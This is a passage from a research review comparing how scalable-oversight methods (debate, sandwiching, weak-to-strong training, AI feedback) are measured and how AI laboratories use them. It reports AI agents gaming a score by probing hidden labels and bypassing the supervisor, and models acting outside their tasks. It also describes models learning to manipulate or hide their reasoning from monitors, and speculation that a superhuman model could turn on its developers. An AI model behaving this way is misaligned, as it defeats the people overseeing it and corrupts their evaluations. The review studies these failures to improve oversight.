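The gaps on the other tasks were also small, between 2.3 and 3.9 points, because the two models were similar in size. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and would like to repeat the experiment with larger models. Debate's PGR of 0.76 on SciQ happens to match the recalculated figure for DeepMind's experiment, but debate recovered 2.6 points of a 3.4-point gap on SciQ, compared with 8.0 points of a 10.6-point gap in DeepMind's experiment.

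The two experiments also use debate differently. At Alibaba, debate helped train a weak supervisor that had access to correct labels. At DeepMind, it gave a fixed judge more information, and the strong model learned from the judge's verdicts. A laboratory could in principle do both, so the two scores do not measure competing versions of the same method.

### Correct answers and harmless replies

In DeepMind's experiment, AI feedback means a model decides whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, while in Constitutional AI it means a model decides which of two replies better follows a written principle. The experiment therefore compares debate with AI feedback on a question of fact and does not show which would make an assistant less harmful.

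The variant in which the judge chose between two solutions is closer in form to Constitutional AI, and it led to even faster hacking than the baseline. The judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than its correctness. The test was preliminary, and unlike Bai and colleagues, the researchers did not train a separate preference model on the choices.

The DeepMind researchers chose mathematics because it let them see when the judge was wrong. If they had studied harmlessness, they could not have trained a ceiling model on true answers, calculated the judge's MCC or identified when quality began to fall. They also expect a judge to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones when there is no objective answer. Debate could help more on such tasks because the judge needs more help, or less because the critic has no objective error to point out.

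For future work on these tasks, they suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the answer key. Researchers could then calculate a PGR for harmlessness, but the ceiling would be agreement with the more powerful model, even where that model is wrong.

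## Can the units be put on a common scale?

Burns and colleagues think researchers could use the weak-to-strong setup to compare different kinds of oversight methods, but that would take new experiments. To compare existing results, a reader would have to convert one unit into another.

### Floors, ceilings and types of scale

The experiments that defined the four units differ in most of the ways that matter for a conversion:

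| Approach | Floor | Ceiling | Scorer | Did the method train a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Unaided person | Estimated accuracy of experts | Answer key | No |
| Debate | Judge with no help, or with consultancy | Judge with the whole text | Answer key | No |
| Weak-to-strong training | Weak supervisor | Strong model trained on correct answers | Answer key | Yes |
| AI feedback | None | None | Crowdworkers | Yes |

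The units are also different types of scale. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a handbook chapter on educational testing, describes S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification of scales. An ordinal scale only puts things in order. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, and a ratio scale also has a natural zero. Elo ratings form an interval scale, provided the Elo formula fits the data. Accuracy is a ratio scale when it counts right answers, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of how well a method supervises. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the errors, while going from 85% to 95% removes two thirds, and the percentages don't show which is the greater achievement.

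### Debate and sandwiching as PGRs

The PGR formula works for any experiment with a floor, a result and a ceiling. The PGRs below are new calculations from published accuracies. In the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, the model judge was right 48% of the time without help, 75.6% with debate and 92.5% with the whole story:

PGR = (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 = 0.62

The same calculation works for the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, using individual accuracies and the published estimates for experts:

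| Result | Floor | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, model judge (75.6%) | No help (48%) | Whole story (92.5%) | 0.62 |
| Debate, model judge (75.6%) | Consultancy (54%) | Whole story (92.5%) | 0.56 |
| Debate, human judges (88%) | No help (60%) | Published readers' score (89%) | 0.97 |
| Debate, human judges (88%) | No help (60%) | Perfect score (100%) | 0.70 |
| Sandwiching, MMLU (75.4%) | Person alone (57.2%) | Experts (90%) | 0.55 |
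| Sandwiching, MMLU (75.4%) | Model alone (65.6%) | Experts (90%) | 0.40 |
| Sandwiching, QuALITY (76.8%) | Person alone (48.6%) | Experts (93.5%) | 0.63 |
| Sandwiching, QuALITY (76.8%) | Model alone (66.9%) | Experts (93.5%) | 0.37 |

The PGR for human judges depends heavily on a ceiling that Khan and colleagues did not measure. They cite 89% accuracy from an earlier study in which people could read the story before answering hard QuALITY questions. They consider this a lower bound for their own questions, because they kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. The true ceiling is therefore probably between 89% and 100%. The PGR is 0.97 with the lower ceiling and 0.70 with the higher one, or 0.91 and 0.45 if consultancy is the floor.

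The 90% ceiling for MMLU is a guess. The PGR would rise from 0.55 to 0.65 if experts scored 85%, and fall to 0.48 if they scored 95%. The PGR also depends on whether individuals or groups are measured. When four people voted on QuALITY questions, it was 0.83, with an unaided group as the floor.

### Equal PGRs, different achievements

Debate with a model judge has a PGR of 0.62, and sandwiching on QuALITY has one of 0.63. Consultancy with human judges also comes to 0.62 if the ceiling is 89%, since (78 − 60) / (89 − 60) is 18/29. These near-identical numbers describe three different things:

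- **Debate:** A model that could not see the story chose between two answers after reading arguments for both. The ceiling was the same model with the story, so the gap was one of information.
- **Consultancy:** People who could not see the story chose between two answers after hearing one side, which was false half the time.
- **Sandwiching:** People had the story but only five minutes to answer, and they questioned an assistant about four options. The ceiling was a team with unlimited time.

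Consultancy looks as good as debate when methods are ranked by PGR, but debate beat consultancy with both kinds of judge in the same experiment.

In one of the best-known weak-to-strong results, Burns and colleagues found a similar PGR, typically recovering about half of the gap on language tasks when they trained GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor. But their student answers new questions by itself, whereas the judge needs a new debate for every question. For a closer comparison, researchers could train a student on debate verdicts and calculate the student's PGR. Bowman and colleagues expect that answers from human-model teams could also serve as training data, but they did not test this.

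PGR cancels out one difference between these experiments, the number of answer options. The usual correction for guessing replaces each accuracy with (accuracy − g) / (1 − g), where g is the accuracy of blind guessing. This subtracts the same amount from the floor, the result and the ceiling and divides all three by the same number, so the PGR does not change.

Other reasonable changes of scale do affect PGR. Elo ratings are based on log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Calculating PGR from the log-odds of a right answer instead of from accuracy gives more weight to improvements near 100%. Debate with a model judge then has a PGR of 0.47 instead of 0.62, consultancy with human judges 0.51, and sandwiching on QuALITY 0.46. Neither version is correct. PGRs from different parts of the accuracy range are comparable only if a percentage point represents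 the same improvement throughout the range, and none of these experiments tests that.

### Why harmlessness ratings have no PGR

The lack of a fixed zero in Elo ratings would not by itself rule out a PGR, because a PGR uses only differences between scores. If the weaker of two reference models were rated 0, the stronger 200 and a new model 100, the new model's PGR would be 0.5.

No rating counts as full success. If a later model reached a rating of 400 and became the new ceiling, the first model's PGR would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, even though its replies had not become more harmful. Human performance is not a natural ceiling either, since crowdworkers preferred responses from one of Anthropic's 2022 assistants to those written by professional writers.

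Win rates run from 0% to 100%, but they measure a model only relative to its opponent. A 100-point Elo lead means winning 64% of comparisons, which is 28% of the way from an even match to winning every time. But a model that never gave a harmful reply would win only half of its comparisons with another such model, so this measure would show no progress. Win rates also depend on the raters' instructions, such as the rule about evasive replies.

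The 0-to-4 harmfulness scale has a best possible score, so it could supply a ceiling. However, Bai and colleagues warn that these scores may be poorly calibrated, because workers may differ on what deserves a 3. A PGR based on them would also leave out the openness that the comparison tests rewarded.

### Safety headroom closed

Researchers can avoid the missing ceiling by replacing preferences with tests that have a perfect score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did this in August 2026 for ten kinds of misbehaviour. For each test, they calculate

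headroom closed = (score after training − score before training) / (perfect score − score before training)

If a model behaves well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed half of the headroom. The formula has the same form as PGR, but its floor is the model's own earlier score and its ceiling is 100%, which takes no extra training run to establish. If the same model could reach only 80% when trained on correct labels, using 80% as the ceiling would give 0.75 instead of 0.5.

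Each kind of misbehaviour has three to five tests, and the researchers combine the results with a geometric mean. For example, a method that closes 90% of the headroom on one test and 10% on another gets √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, instead of the ordinary average of 50%. A method gets zero unless it beats the starting score on every test.

Claude Opus 4.8 agents proposed training methods for small open models and could see how each method scored, but not the test questions. A method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, could not copy a stronger model's behaviour and could not significantly reduce scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods closed these shares of the headroom:

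| Misbehaviour | Model trained | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violations | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
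| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Luck somewhat inflates these scores, because each is usually the best of 150 or more attempts. But luck doesn't explain all of the improvement, since for all ten kinds the leading method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen.

The tests for reward hacking may be easier than those for sycophancy, and flaws in a test can make a perfect score impossible, so we can't conclude from the 96% and the 26% that reward hacking is almost solved and sycophancy is not. The scale is more useful for comparing two ways of training the same model. In a separate experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In an automated audit covering all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agent's best method closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour,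 compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This comparison favours the agent's method, because the agent chose it from more than 50 attempts by their scores in the same audit.

That experiment also ruled out methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. Testing refusals separately addresses evasiveness more openly than an instruction to crowdworkers does.

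The measure could place a model trained with AI feedback and one trained with debate on the same scale if both started from the same model and took the same tests. It cannot convert the 2022 Elo scores, because nobody has run those assistants through these tests. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that existing tests can detect, and they contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, citing scalable oversight as an example. A high score therefore means that training fixed a known fault, but it does not show that a weak supervisor could have found that fault.

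### When two tests can share a scale

People who design school tests have studied such conversions for about a century. In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested statistically linking the existing tests instead, and Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether that was possible. The council concluded that a single scale for all state and commercial tests was not feasible, and that using fewer tests would not help much unless they were very similar. Celsius converts exactly to Fahrenheit because both measure temperature. A formula that turns a reading score into a mathematics score is easy to calculate, but the result has no clear meaning because the tests measure different skills.

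Equating, the strictest kind of link between two tests, makes their scores interchangeable. Test designers generally require five things: the tests must measure the same ability, they must be equally reliable, the conversion must work in both directions, it must be the same for every group of people, and test takers must have no reason to prefer one test to the other. We can apply these conditions here by treating each unit as a test and each oversight method as a student who takes it.

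The units do not measure the same ability. Judge accuracy in debate and accuracy in sandwiching experiments are the most similar, since both count right answers from a supervisor with AI help. Performance gap recovered (PGR) in weak-to-strong training measures what a student model learned, and a harmlessness rating measures which replies people like.

The units also differ in reliability, since PGR becomes very noisy when the gap is small. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) repeats the testing lore that people who expect to do badly should choose the less reliable test, because it gives them a better chance of a high score by luck. Similarly, a laboratory with a weak method would gain most from reporting a PGR over a small gap.

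Converting scores by statistical prediction fails the requirement to work in both directions. When Virginia changed its school tests in the 1990s, 596 pupils took both the old and the new mathematics test, and the correlation between their scores was 0.81. A pupil one standard deviation above average on the old test would have a predicted score 0.81 standard deviations above average on the new one. Predicting back from that score gives 0.66 on the old test, not the original 1. A prediction from PGR to judge accuracy would shrink in the same way, and researchers would need many methods with both scores to calculate it.

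The link may also differ between groups. Dorans and Holland (2000) developed measures of this difference in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*. In North Carolina, researchers who used the state's mathematics test to predict results on a national one had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. The discrepancy in the debate experiment is much larger. Debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points with a model judge and 10 with people. A rule that added 22 points to every consultancy score would predict that people judge debates with 100% accuracy.

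Weaker links between scales have less strict requirements. The weakest, moderation, matches the distributions of scores or relies on people's judgement of which scores are equivalent, and it supports only very general comparisons. Treating a PGR of 0.62 in debate as equivalent to 0.62 in weak-to-strong training is at best moderation.

Test designers can improve a link by giving both groups a shared third test, called an anchor. QuALITY could have been an anchor for debate and sandwiching, but the two experiments differed in time limits, number of options and access to the story. Anchors are also expensive and do not last. In the 1970s, the US government paid a million dollars for a study that linked eight reading tests, with about 200,000 pupils in one phase alone. The results were obsolete when they came out, mainly because the tests had changed, and AI models change considerably faster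 than those tests did.

Incentives can also undermine a link. California once considered letting school districts choose among several linked tests and rewarding schools for high scores. Many experts doubted that the links would be good enough, and many people feared that districts would pick the test that best suited their curriculum. The state chose a single test for everyone. Like those districts, AI laboratories have an incentive to choose favorably, since they pick the units for reporting their own results.

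### Judge accuracy and agent score difference

One exact conversion is possible between judge accuracy and a simplified form of ASD, the measure of how much better an AI scores when it argues for the true answer. Let p(true) be the share of runs in which the judge accepts the AI's answer when it is true, and p(false) the corresponding share when it is false. If the AI argues for each equally often,

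accuracy = [p(true) + 1 − p(false)] / 2

and therefore p(true) − p(false) = 2 × accuracy − 1. For the model judge in the debate experiment, this difference is 0.08 with consultancy and 0.51 with debate. An ASD based on plain differences would thus contain the same information as judge accuracy in both cases.

Sudhir and colleagues use logarithms or squared errors to calculate the agent score difference (ASD), and these versions cannot be calculated from accuracy alone. Acceptance rates of 0.90 and 0.82 differ by 0.08, as do rates of 0.30 and 0.22, but the logarithmic ASD is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.31 for the second. Researchers would have to publish the judge's probabilities for each run, which takes little work if they have kept them. Even then, ASD would not cover performance gap recovered (PGR) or the existing sandwiching results.

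### Counting the labels a method saves

Another possible unit is the number of correct labels a developer would need to get the same result without the method. Mallen and Belrose (2024) provide data for trying this in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They treat scalable oversight as the problem of bringing out an ability that a model already has as cheaply as possible. In their main example, a correct label costs $1 in an imaginary currency, and a weak label from a small model costs $0.10.

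They trained Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, first on weak labels and then on correct ones. With a very small budget, it was best to buy only weak labels, and with a large one, only correct labels. In between, a mixture was best. They also tried putting two examples with weak labels into each prompt. With the best mixture for each budget, the average accuracy on three language tasks was:

| Training method | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
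|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| With two examples in the prompt | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |

With the examples, training on a budget of $65 reached an accuracy of 75%. Interpolation between the budgets in the table suggests that ordinary training would have needed about $175 to match that, so the examples were worth about $110. At a budget of $257 they were worth nothing, and at $1,025 they were worth about $760. These values are very rough, because accuracy varies by one to three points between runs and a small difference in accuracy can correspond to a large difference in budget. They also mix the two kinds of label. Expressing the value of the examples in correct labels alone would require a separate series of training runs that used only correct labels.

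In principle, debate, sandwiching and weak-to-strong training could all be scored by the number of correct labels needed to train an equally good student. Researchers would train the same student model on each method's labels, then look up how many correct labels give the same performance. This number would be useful where experts are expensive, because developers could use it to estimate whether a method that improves the judge's accuracy by ten points saves them much money.

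But the exchange rate depends on the student model. Mallen and Belrose found that larger models generally need fewer labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92% on MMLU after training on just ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepted, so a method that only matched this result on that task would be worth at most ten labels. For tasks that no expert can judge, correct labels cannot be bought, so the unit cannot be calculated. For harmlessness, researchers could count the human preference labels that AI feedback replaces, but those labels depend on instructions, as the Elo scores do.

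### Training one model by every method

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* could compare debate with AI feedback without converting units, because the researchers trained copies of one model, some with debate and others with AI feedback, and gave them all the same test.

To extend this to all four approaches, researchers would have to use the same starting model, training questions, supervisor and amount of computation for each. Weak-to-strong training would use the supervisor's own answers as labels. Debate and AI feedback would use the supervisor's verdicts on the model's answers, with a critic in debate and without one in AI feedback. In the sandwiching run, the supervisor would question an assistant before labelling. Every run would also need a stopping rule that did not depend on the correct answers.

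The comparison of two methods already took eight main training runs, one of them for the ceiling. Human supervisors would make the larger version far more expensive. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments in over a thousand hours, or at least nine minutes each. If a training run needed 100,000 judgments, they would take 15,000 hours at that pace and cost $300,000 at $20 an hour, the minimum that workers in the sandwiching experiment received. A model could replace the human supervisor, as in most training experiments so far, but the result might not hold for human supervisors.

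A shared test would still not measure the judge's reliability, which can fall even while the model improves, so researchers would have to report it separately. The test would also need an answer key, which limits it to questions that somebody can already answer. Harmlessness would need its own tests, such as those behind safety headroom, and a method could come first on the shared test and last on the harmlessness tests. To combine the two results into a single ranking, researchers would have to decide how many right answers are worth one harmful reply, which no experiment can settle.

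## What the numbers say about each laboratory's approach

The laboratories' documents from 2025 and 2026 describe combining methods rather than committing to one of the four approaches. Monitoring and written descriptions of good behaviour now matter at least as much in these plans as debate or weak-to-strong training, and much of the evidence is not reported in any of the four units.

### Google DeepMind: debate, monitoring and Gemini

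Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They call scalable oversight "amplified oversight", and their goal is for a person's feedback on an AI's output to be as good as if that person understood all the AI's reasons for it and had unlimited ability to reflect. They planned to focus most on debate. In their example, an AI writes a contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether the objection is right.

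The experiments they cite have mixed results. Besides the QuALITY studies, they mention work from 2024 in which people with no coding experience judged debates about code, with mostly negative results. They chose debate mainly for its theoretical properties rather than for judge accuracy, and also because they were more hopeful about improving the overseer's signal than about controlling how a model generalises from a poor one.

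The theory has a known weakness, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater breaks a claim into many smaller ones. Only one is false, and neither side knows which. If there are 100 smaller claims, an opponent who must pick one at random will miss the flaw 99% of the time. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a newer version, prover-estimator debate, that makes progress on this problem. The opponent estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, and the first debater must say which estimate is unreasonable, which they can't do without knowing where the flaw is.

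In July 2026, the amplified oversight team was putting most of its effort into debate experiments it had not yet published. The training results came out a month later. Debate is only one part of the wider safety group's work, which now concentrates on getting methods into production. The group used to avoid working on the alignment of current Gemini models because they seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now thinks progress on them has a good chance of carrying over to systems that can substantially speed up AI research. The methods that Shah and Farquhar describe as reaching production include monitors for AI agents and detectors based on a model's internal activity, but not debate.

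### OpenAI: written specifications and visible reasoning

In 2024, OpenAI closed the Superalignment team that had produced the weak-to-strong paper. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, lists several safety teams at the company but no named successor and no public alignment agenda. The fullest statement of its approach since then, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, mentions neither debate nor weak-to-strong training.

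Pachocki describes two kinds of alignment training in practical use. The first is AI feedback, which Pachocki calls a core part of how developers make modern assistants. During reinforcement learning, a judge, usually an AI, checks a model's actions against a written specification or constitution, and those that comply earn a reward. The second kind draws on what a model learned in pretraining, for example by training it on documents that encourage good behaviour.

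Training with AI feedback can fail in situations it did not cover. During a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents did not try to trick people into helping them, but they did act outside their task and against the spirit of their training. Good habits from pretraining can also weaken when later training sets very hard goals, because the model learns to distort its reasoning to reach them.

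Checking the results is therefore at least as important to OpenAI as the training. Its "primary bet" has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI tries not to train on this reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. In debate, by contrast, the overseer's verdict is the reward. A method that keeps the overseer's findings out of training has no student trained on them, so it cannot have a PGR in the usual sense.

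Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' written reasoning. That reasoning is increasingly mixed with communication that the company has to supervise, the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. The essay does not quantify the decline.

OpenAI's job advertisements add some detail. *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* describes monitors that look for misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* covers code review, monitoring of agents' actions, and ways to use the monitors' findings in training without making the monitors less reliable. *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes "confessions", in which a model reports the shortcomings of an answer it has just given. These advertisements show what work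 the company is hiring for, but they are weak evidence that its methods work.

### Anthropic: one constitution for training and testing

Anthropic uses the constitution by Askell and colleagues to evaluate its models as well as to train them, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October 2026. Its automated alignment assessment measures how well each model follows the constitution. Recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, add evidence from the models' internal workings.

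Anthropic also checked a representative sample of its training data and rewards against the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat again flagged nothing. This could mean that the data is clean or that the check misses the same problems as the other reviews. Anthropic has since retired its formal goal of upholding the constitution "in its current form" while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment.

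The experimental evidence for this kind of training is stronger. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on advice examples written with the constitution reduced misbehaviour in unfamiliar tests. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. This is good evidence that such documents influence a model's values, but it does not show that a weaker supervisor could tell whether a stronger model had adopted them.

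Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from 2025, describes two approaches to scalable oversight. One uses AI assistance to improve the supervision step by step, and the other relies on a model generalising well from supervision that stays poor. The document lists open problems that Anthropic would like others to work on too, and is not a work plan. It also describes the company's measurements of alignment at the time as focused on "relatively surface-level properties", a focus that was sufficient for chatbots but not for future systems.

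### Methods that changed laboratories

Readers might take a result about debate as a result about Google DeepMind, or one about weak-to-strong training as a result about OpenAI. The history no longer supports that:

| Approach | Early work | Later work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | OpenAI proposed it in 2018 | A team that included Anthropic researchers tested it in 2024, and Google DeepMind trained models with it in 2026 |
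| Weak-to-strong training | OpenAI introduced it in 2023 | Anthropic's agents worked on it in 2026 |
| Human-model collaboration | Anthropic ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022 | Google DeepMind tested human-AI fact-checking in 2025 |
| AI feedback | Anthropic introduced it in 2022 | Google compared it with human feedback in 2023, and OpenAI now uses a form of it |

Researchers have moved between the laboratories. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on the weak-to-strong paper with Burns and colleagues at OpenAI and on the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, is now Anthropic's chief executive. A fair comparison of debate and weak-to-strong training would therefore not amount to comparing the two companies.

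AI feedback is the only one of the four approaches that Pachocki describes as standard practice. Its wide use shows that it is useful and affordable, but not that it will work on models whose outputs its judges cannot understand. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a weaker judge alone was easy to exploit.

### How separate units can hide a failure

A sceptic could argue that each programme's choice of metric makes unfavourable results less likely. Debate research measures the accuracy of the judge, whom debate is supposed to help. PGR measures how far a student surpasses its supervisor, which is the aim of weak-to-strong training. Sandwiching research measures the improvement of a person who has just received an assistant. Harmlessness ratings apply to replies, and Anthropic's 2022 instructions to both the AI judge and the crowdworkers discouraged evasive or preachy ones. Anthropic's current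 assessment goes further, since the constitution both guides the training and sets the standard for the test.

Researchers naturally measure the step they are trying to improve, so all the programmes can honestly report progress at the same time. In 2026, Anthropic reported large gains from both weak-to-strong and constitution-based training, and Google DeepMind reported a gain from debate. All three results can be correct, but a reader cannot tell from them which method would most improve the next model, or whether one of them is no longer worth the money.

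The argument is right about ranking, but several failures are public because researchers measured something besides their main score. Each project below could have looked like a success if it had published that score alone. Wen and colleagues tried a method on a production model and found no clear gain. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like the test did not help on a broader audit. In the debate experiment by Wells and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate, and the researchers discovered only by examining the judge separately that the critic was misleading it.

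Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had invested in sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. According to Shah and Farquhar, the researchers then tried these tools on a variety of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere. They could see the failure because they judged the tools by their usefulness for other work, a kind of test that oversight methods have seldom faced.

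### Complementary methods still need comparing

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023) that nobody needs a ranking because the methods work together. Either weak-to-strong generalization or scalable oversight could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but Leike expected developers to combine them. For example, people could judge a set of debates, and a strong model could learn to extend their judgements to new debates. Developers could also train a model with one approach and use the other to check it.

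Leike wanted such checks because relying on weak-to-strong training for tasks that nobody can evaluate requires a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably know when its developers were taking that leap, and that would be a natural time for it to turn against them.

A developer who combines complementary methods still needs to estimate whether together they are enough, and the published PGRs and judge accuracies do not provide that estimate. In the same essay, Leike offers rough guesses of this kind. Developers might have to align models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining computation of a human-level model, which is four factors of ten. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one of them, and the fact that checking work is easier than doing it might cover another one or two. That would leave one or two for scalable oversight or other methods.

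Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, also wanted researchers to mix the approaches freely, but said that anyone who develops one kind of method should compare it with baselines of the other kind or with a hybrid. They proposed two tests. In the first, the strong model does not resist oversight, and researchers withhold the correct answers and see which method performs best. In the second, a red team produces copies of the strong model that try to undermine the method, which must work anyway. They acknowledged that the second test may be unfair to some weak-to-strong methods, because a method that reads a model's internal signals would face a red team with more control over those signals than a real model is likely to have.

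Researchers have followed this advice only in part. Lang and colleagues combined debate with weak-to-strong training. Wen and colleagues tested a critique-writing baseline that is close to half of a debate. This put an oversight method and weak-to-strong training on a single PGR scale, although only with small models. Google DeepMind compared debate with AI feedback but not with weak-to-strong training. The closest it came to the red-team test was instructing the models to mislead the judge, which its researchers call mild.

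There was also a practical reason not to combine debate with weak-to-strong training in 2023. The weak models in OpenAI's experiments could not have followed a debate, and models that could were not much weaker than the best available. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment suggests that this is now less of a problem, since its judge could assess critiques of a model that became more capable than the judge during training.

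### Results that outsiders do not see

The published numbers would matter less if the laboratories chose their methods using better evidence from production. Some of that evidence exists. Google DeepMind had unpublished debate results in July 2026. OpenAI runs monitors on its largest training runs, and Pachocki cites internal evaluations of them. Anthropic shares its full roadmap with its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publishes a redacted version.

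The companies' publications give this reply only limited support. Google DeepMind cited a theoretical reason for preferring debate, not a production result. The clearest public test of weak-to-strong training in production, the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, was inconclusive. Companies also have commercial and security reasons for keeping results private, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that the hidden results are all bad. But an outsider cannot count them as evidence for a method.

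### One metric as a target

A shared score could do harm if every laboratory optimised for it. The best evidence for this is how agents gamed the score in the study by Wen and colleagues. Some agents worked out the correct labels for the five questions they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the PGR rose or fell. Others tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed both the weak supervisor and the strong student.

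Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

These agents were optimising PGR, though, which is one programme's own unit, so keeping four separate units does not prevent this kind of gaming. Separate units give each laboratory its own target and make rivals less likely to check its results. The evidence better supports using several shared tests, including some that developers have never seen. Wen and colleagues now regard designing good evaluations as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

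### Missing tests on deployed models

Even a common unit would not show whether a method made a released model safer, which matters most to the public. To find that out, researchers need an ablation, in which they train the same model again without the method and compare the two versions. If the model performs equally well with and without debate, high judge accuracy in another experiment matters little in practice.

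The laboratories have published parts of this evidence. Kutasov and colleagues gave an existing Claude model different kinds of additional training, and Li and colleagues changed the specification while keeping the later training the same. Shah and Farquhar list an analysis of how parts of Gemini's training affect its safety, whose title credits supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example replies. If those examples account for most of Gemini's safety, a better reward from debate might change the current model little. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and credits advances OpenAI had long worked on, but does not name them or give a measurement.

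None of these publications compares a released model with an otherwise identical one that lacked debate, weak-to-strong training or AI feedback. I think this omission matters more than the lack of a common unit, because such a comparison can use any sensible test that is given to both versions. Running it at full scale would be expensive, and deliberately leaving out a safety method carries risks, so developers may have to use smaller models or keep the weakened version inside the laboratory.

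### What outsiders can infer today

The published numbers do not show that one laboratory's approach deserves more funding than another's, but they do support narrower decisions. Debate is worth further training experiments because it resisted reward hacking for longer than AI feedback in the one direct comparison at Google DeepMind. Weak-to-strong methods need tests on larger models before anyone relies on a PGR near 1.

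Independent researchers could make some of the missing comparisons. Wen and colleagues have released their datasets, baselines and testing environment, so another group could add a debate method and score it against the same floor and ceiling. Ablations on frontier models would be harder. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million grant to a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, says that outsiders often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computation. Grants will not produce these ablations unless the laboratories also provide access.

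A high PGR or judge accuracy is the result of an experiment, often on other models and on questions with known answers, so it is not evidence that a product is safe. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the developer used the method on the released model, what happened without it, and how the model did on tests that the developer had not trained for. It could also ask for the result at a stopping point chosen without an answer key. Only people with access to internal records could check the replies. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support such access for independent evaluators.

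New researchers should choose a question before a laboratory, because any of the three laboratories may use the same method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists several tasks where the need is greatest, including summaries of long documents, open-ended research and difficult value judgements. Nobody has yet shown that debate training helps with these tasks. A study of any of them would be more informative if it included a well-tuned baseline from a rival approach and reported the judge's errors separately from the trained model's performance.
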